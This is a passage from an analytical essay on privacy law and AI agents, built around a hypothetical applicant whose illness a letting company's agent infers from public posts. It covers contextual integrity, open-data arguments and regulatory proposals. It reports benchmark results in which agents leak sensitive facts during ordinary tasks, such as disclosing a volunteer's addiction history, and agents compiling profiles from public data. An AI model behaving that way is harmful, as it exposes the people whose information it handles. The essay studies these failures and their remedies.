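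The company could fairly dispute the row on recipients, because a court listing is open to everybody, including landlords, and a landlord could have sat in the courtroom. It can't make the same argument about the information type, because the court never published a prediction. If the agent had only passed on the two names and the date, the objection would rest mainly on the transmission principle and would be weaker.

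The listing still has to go through the fourth step. Landlords have a real interest in avoiding arrears, and other tenants may pay for arrears through higher rents. But a tenant who expects a lawsuit to keep her from renting her next flat may let her landlord keep the deposit instead of suing, and then the court fails to do the job for which it publishes its business. An unpaid judgment would be much easier to defend as a source, because it at least shows who won.

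The clinic post is a simpler case. Her health has almost no bearing on her rent, and if people can lose a home by thanking a clinic in public, they will stop doing it and other patients will no longer see their recommendations. Under the theory, the company could still ask her for payslips without any loss of privacy, because Nissenbaum lists tenants giving building owners details of their finances among the perfectly appropriate flows of information.

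Inferences need separate treatment. Nissenbaum repeats a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and remarks that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest committed the murder, though neither remark reveals this on its own. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain in which new information feeds on older information, and asks whether the norms for the older information are enough to govern the new. In Meera's case they are not, because a norm about thank-you notes does not cover who may know that she is ill.

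Contextual integrity is hardest to apply to data with no everyday meaning, such as mouse clicks or bare coordinates, because no context has norms about it. Clearview's face vectors are similar, since no norms about them existed before companies began to compute them.

Nissenbaum has also become more open to adding use as a sixth parameter, as a collaborator had urged. This would help with agents, because a company may properly obtain a court record, for example to check an applicant's identity, and later feed it into a score. The record's use has then changed even though no one new has received it.

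### What the word "public" leaves out

Companies often defend their practices by pointing out that the data was publicly available. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that this describes only the type of information and leaves out who receives it and on what terms. They find the argument in the privacy policies of OpenAI and Clearview, and data brokers used it for decades to justify building files from public records. Reclassifying some data as private, as the United States did with Social Security numbers, helps only until AI can infer the protected fact from other data.

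In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog finds no settled definition of "public" in American law. He argues that calling information public effectively permits its use, though it sounds like a description, so a court or company that uses the label should have to justify the result. On this view, the fact that anyone could have read the information doesn't settle whether its use is acceptable.

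In *The Great Scrape*, Hartzog and Daniel Solove apply the point to AI developers. They accept that scraping makes search engines, web archives and much research possible, but argue that it conflicts with nearly every principle in privacy law, including transparency, consent, limits on purpose and data minimisation. They add that American courts sometimes protect privacy in information exposed to the public. For example, the Supreme Court has recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in location data about cars on public roads.

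That precedent restrains the police but does little against a letting company. The argument from principles also depends on the country. If California's privacy law exempts a scraper from certain rules, the scraper does not break that law by ignoring them, so there Solove and Hartzog are in effect arguing that the exemption is a mistake.

### What people say about public records

If contexts have norms, researchers should be able to detect them. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of business ethics, and Nissenbaum have tried to do so with factorial vignettes. Each respondent rates a series of short scenarios that vary several details at once, such as who receives the information and why. The researchers then use statistical analysis to separate the effect of each detail.

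Older surveys asked people how sensitive they found their health or financial data, without mentioning a recipient or a purpose. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) added those details in scenarios and found that context and use strongly influenced which information people treated as sensitive. Respondents also disliked commercial use of information people had willingly disclosed, which is close to Meera's complaint about the clinic post.

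A follow-up, *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017), started instead with information that American agencies commonly hold in open files, such as voter registration and property ownership. People's ratings were highly sensitive to the recipient and the source of the information, which suggests they did not believe that public data was free for anyone to use.

The two studies are good evidence that ordinary people don't judge privacy only by whether information is public or private. They are weaker evidence about agents, because both predate software that lets anyone compile a file on a stranger in minutes. In a small, more recent survey by Chen and colleagues, respondents disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all. Martin and Nissenbaum themselves treat popular opinion as only one of the things that make an expectation legitimate, which is sensible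 because a majority can be comfortable with a practice that harms a minority.

### Objections to contextual integrity

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis accepts that the theory has become perhaps the dominant one among scholars of privacy policy, and asks what would happen if courts adopted it. He imagines a neutral judge hearing disputes between individuals and companies that collect data, and predicts that over time the companies would win.

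His first reason is that the fourth step requires the judge to consider autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security, wealth and other values, but does not rank them. It is also uncertain which context applies. Nissenbaum has compared a web search to research in a public library, which implies that Google should keep searches confidential. Google could answer that its users are customers. It could also accept the comparison and argue that it may demand identification before every search, since Diamantis had to show his driving licence to get his son a library card. In disputes like these, the side with more lawyers has an advantage.

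The library example is less damaging than it looks, because libraries check identity to make sure that borrowed books are returned, and visitors can usually read there without a card. But making arguments like this in court costs money.

His point about time is harder to answer. A company that changes a practice slowly may never depart noticeably from the norm, because the norm changes too. Mistakes by judges also have unequal effects, since a company can alter a detail of a wrongly forbidden practice and try again, while people get used to a wrongly allowed one and a later judge measures the next step against it. Nissenbaum conceded in her 2010 book that the theory seems to offer no defence against this kind of gradual change.

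Critics on the other side complain that the theory favours the past. Landlords have long asked around about prospective tenants, and some have used what they heard to keep out people they disliked. If that habit counts as the established norm, the theory starts by presuming in its favour, and an agent that repeats neighbours' gossip may seem to follow it. Nissenbaum defends the presumption because an established norm usually represents a compromise among many interests. She accepts that a norm may instead reflect what powerful people wanted, and relies on her evaluation of norms to expose such cases, which leaves the work of exposing them to the people the norm hurts.

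Courts can apply at least some of this reasoning. Canada's Federal Court readily identified why tribunals publish decisions and saw that Globe24h's paid removal service was unrelated to that purpose. But the regulation it applied had already specified the relevant purpose, which suggests that contextual integrity works better as a guide for rule-makers than as a rule for judges. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point to American health privacy law, which specifies who may receive which kind of information and what they may do with it. A similar statute would leave judges much less to balance, and its rules would not shift as people's habits change. Diamantis's criticism would then apply mainly to the legislature, where companies' lawyers are also active. He offers no better theory and acknowledges that the alternatives may be worse.

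### Software that applies the theory

Norms too vague for a court might still be good enough to guide an agent. A human assistant usually knows not to mention a colleague's divorce in a meeting invitation, although no rule covers it. Agents often lack this tact. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) first tested an agent running on the OpenClaw software on 240 office and household tasks. The agent leaked information in 87 of them, and completed the task in 67 of those 87. In one case it told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's history of addiction.

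The researchers then built a larger test, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. An agent handles someone's email, calendar, notes and social media posts while new messages keep arriving. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the agent can complete every task without telling anyone else. Six models did most of the work well, but none got through much more than half of the sequences without a leak.

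PrivacyFlow is the researchers' remedy. Before the agent acts, a planning model goes through these steps:

1. It rates how sensitive the information is and looks for moves from one context to another, such as family news going into a public post.
2. It breaks the task into steps and records for each piece of information where it came from, whom it concerns and why someone collected it.
3. It works out what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know.
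4. It checks each flow against the norms of the original context.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user, after removing or blurring details that the task does not need.

The table shows the share of sequences in which the judges detected no leak, and the average task score, where 1 means the agent did everything the user wanted.

| Model | No leak, ordinary agent | No leak, PrivacyFlow | Task score, ordinary agent | Task score, PrivacyFlow |
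|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 82% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 75% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 69% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 59% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Telling the agent to respect privacy had little effect. On the three models given this instruction, the share of tasks without a leak changed by about three percentage points at most, and for one model it fell. Some of Wen and Li's agents did obey an instruction not to identify people, but their task openly conflicted with it, whereas an agent that forwards a document with one sentence it should have left out has no such conflict to alert it.

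PrivacyFlow improves results, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash it took almost four times as long and used about three times as much text. Asking the user also helps, but GPT-5.4 asked in 89% of tasks, which leaves much of the thinking to the user. The simulated user accepted most plans, while a real one might be stricter or stop reading the questions. Language models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so any blind spots in those models also affect the test.

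The results do show that software can use the theory's descriptive half, the comparison of flows with norms. They are little evidence about the evaluative half, because the benchmark fixes in advance who may know what, which is what people disagree about in a real dispute. Diamantis cites a 2017 review of computer science papers on contextual integrity, which found that none had based its technical work on the evaluative half.

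Meera would gain little from PrivacyFlow as it stands. It stops an agent from disclosing people's information to outsiders, but in her case the company reading the profile is the user. If the agent is unsure, it asks the company. PrivacyFlow's first step also puts public data in the lowest of four sensitivity levels, so the clinic post would start with almost no protection, although the step that looks for inferences might notice the illness. An earlier system that the researchers describe, AirGapAgent, seems easier to adapt because it gives an agent only the data it needs for its task before it talks to anyone else. A letting agent built this way would see the payslips but would never open her social media page.

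No one has to build agents that carry personal data between private and professional settings. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act does not adequately deal with such agents.

### The case for open data

Bambauer, an American law professor, contrasts two models of privacy law in a *Yale Law Journal* essay. In the property model, people control whether others collect their data, and losing that control is itself a harm. In the tort model, named after the law of civil wrongs, nobody has an automatic right to exclude others, and the law manages the risks of particular activities, as it does with driving. She wants privacy law to move towards the tort model.

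Under that model, Meera has no complaint about the agent's reading, but she has a strong one about the illness falsely attributed to her and the flat she lost, perhaps stronger than under some privacy statutes. Her difficulty, as is usual in tort, would be discovering what happened and then proving it.

Two of Bambauer's earlier articles give the reasons for leaving data collection unrestricted. *Is Data Speech?* (2014) argues that free speech includes the freedom to learn, so a law that stops people from gathering facts because of what they might find out needs the same strong justification as a limit on speaking. The Supreme Court moved in that direction in *Sorrell*. *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), which she published as Jane Yakowitz, treats anonymised research data as a shared resource. One person who withdraws her record gains a little privacy and barely affects research, but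 if many people withdraw theirs, the data becomes useless or misleading for everyone.

The second article also argued that the risks of anonymised data were mostly theoretical. That was a reasonable view in 2011, but Ko and colleagues' test with the Netflix data makes it much harder to defend. Bambauer could still reply that experiments show only what is possible and that few victims have been documented, though someone rejected because of an anonymised record would rarely find out that it was the reason.

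Journalism offers the clearest example of what open data can do. In 2016 ProPublica, an American newsroom, obtained the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Its reporters checked the scores against public criminal records and found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones, though the maker disputed the analysis. The reporters had to look up named people in court files, much as Meera's letting company did, and they could not have done this if every defendant had needed to agree.

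Researchers also have a stake in open data. Palk and Muralidhar argue in *A Free Ride* that public worry about government databases has led agencies to release less data, or to remove so much from it that it has limited use. Researchers then turn to data brokers, who collect much of their data free from public sources but charge more than many universities can afford. A privacy rule that closes an official source may therefore leave the same information available for a fee.

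Small companies argue that open data helps them compete, because Google and Meta hold enormous amounts of data about their own users while a new company has to rely on the open web. The Ninth Circuit used a version of this argument in *hiQ*, citing concerns about information monopolies. The argument is strongest against rules that let big platforms decide who may scrape them. It does not explain why a new company should be free to infer people's illnesses from public data.

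### The ITIF proposals

ITIF's March 2026 briefing, by Daniel Castro, turns the case for open data into three recommendations. Governments should regulate harmful outputs and leave training data alone, which could include forbidding AI systems to disclose non-public personal information. Industry should develop voluntary norms so that people know when an agent is contacting them. And developers should have a safe harbour, a guarantee that they are acting lawfully, if they:

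- obey machine-readable signals from websites that opt out;
- use automated tools to filter sensitive personal information out of training data;
- publish a general description of the data they used.

Castro's practical argument for the output rule is good. Developers may be unable to honour a right to have one's data removed from a trained model, but they can at least test and block a model's outputs. His argument about competitiveness is weaker. He notes that in 2025 American organisations produced 40 notable foundation models, Chinese ones 15 and EU ones three, and suggests that access to data may be part of the reason. But China also has a general privacy law with conditions on public data, and the three places differ greatly in capital and computing power, so these figures cannot establish how much data rules matter.

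The safe harbour is closer to the European regulators' position than the briefing's tone suggests. The EDPB gives an example of a text developer who would generally pass the balancing test, and that developer meets similar conditions. The largest difference is that the EDPB's developer uses only content that the people concerned published themselves. Castro does not require this, so a developer could train on the neighbour's post about Meera unless the site had opted out or a filter had caught it.

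### Profiles that contain nothing private

A ban on disclosing non-public information would not cover most of the contents of the files that Chen and colleagues' agent compiled on volunteers, because they were largely public facts. Mireshghallah and Li list this kind of aggregation as a separate type of privacy incident, because nothing leaks and the person harmed may never have used an AI system. Castro mentions that agents can assemble detailed profiles from scattered sources, but none of his recommendations addresses this risk.

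People-search websites already show the danger of compiling publicly available personal information. *Brokering Safety*, a *California Law Review* article, describes a woman it calls Ella, who changed her name, phone number, city and career to escape a stalker, but he kept finding her. The article attributes this to the trade in profiles that data brokers compile, partly from public records such as voter registrations, and Ella lived in fear of the people-search sites that listed her. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, the standard defence of such sites is that the information was already publicly available, so organising it makes no difference. It made a difference to Ella, because a stalker who had to visit every county office in the country would probably have given up.

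Defenders of output rules can rightly say that stalking is already a crime and that the law should punish the stalker, but that helps Meera only after he has found her. They can also argue that the rule might cover more than it seems to, since an inferred illness that nobody has published is arguably non-public. On that reading, the agent could not report Meera's illness, but it could still report her neighbour's complaint, her commute and the places she visits every week.

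The last reply is the best one. A rule against compiling public facts would also catch a newspaper profile of a minister, a biography or a check on a builder. Any workable version has to consider who is compiling the facts, about whom and for what purpose, which brings several of Nissenbaum's parameters into the output rule. Contextual integrity also relies on the case for open data. A regulator who applied it to ProPublica's investigation would have to find the investigation appropriate, most likely because of the public benefit that defenders of open data stress.

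### Proposals in between

Several proposals avoid choosing between the two theories. They differ most in who sets the limit and whether it affects a search for one named person.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Effect on a search for one person | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable preferences | The website | Only if the agent checks them | People on sites that allow everything |
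| Registered objections | The person | Strong, if the register is complete | People who have not registered |
| Limits on scale | Lawmakers or platforms | Little or none | Anyone who is searched for individually |
| Limits on decisions | Lawmakers | Strong, once a decision follows | People harmed without a formal decision |

Machine-readable preferences are the easiest to adopt. Internet standards engineers are working on signals that go beyond robots.txt, so that a site could, for instance, allow search engines to index it but refuse AI training. ITIF also describes digital signatures that let a website verify which company's crawler is visiting, which would provide a record if the crawler broke the rules. A letting agent's search is neither indexing nor training, so it would need its own category. Only the site can set these preferences, so Meera cannot set one for the forum where her neighbour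 complains about her.

Registered objections give the choice to the person. California's deletion platform and the demands under New Jersey's Daniel's Law already work this way, and the opt-out before collection that the EDPB suggests would too. An agent could check a register before opening any pages. But names are ambiguous, so the register would need enough detail to tell one Meera from another. Leaking a list of people who particularly want to stay hidden would also be dangerous. A register also suits people who foresee trouble. Ella would have registered at once, but Meera probably would not have thought of it until after her rejection.

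Limits on scale that count pages cover mass scraping but don't cover a search for one applicant. If they counted people instead, a company that routinely searched for thousands of applicants a year could take on extra duties even though each search was small. Small landlords would remain free to look someone up.

Limits on decisions, such as China's consent rule for major effects and the GDPR's Article 22, fit Meera's case best. They would not restrict ProPublica, whose reporters decided nothing about any defendant, and Bambauer's tort model could accommodate them. Defenders of open data lose little, because the facts stay available. But much harm can happen without a formal decision. A stalker, a jealous colleague or a neighbour with an assistant only wants the information. Limits on decisions would not stop these people, so protection would have to come from a register or a restriction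 on compiling addresses.
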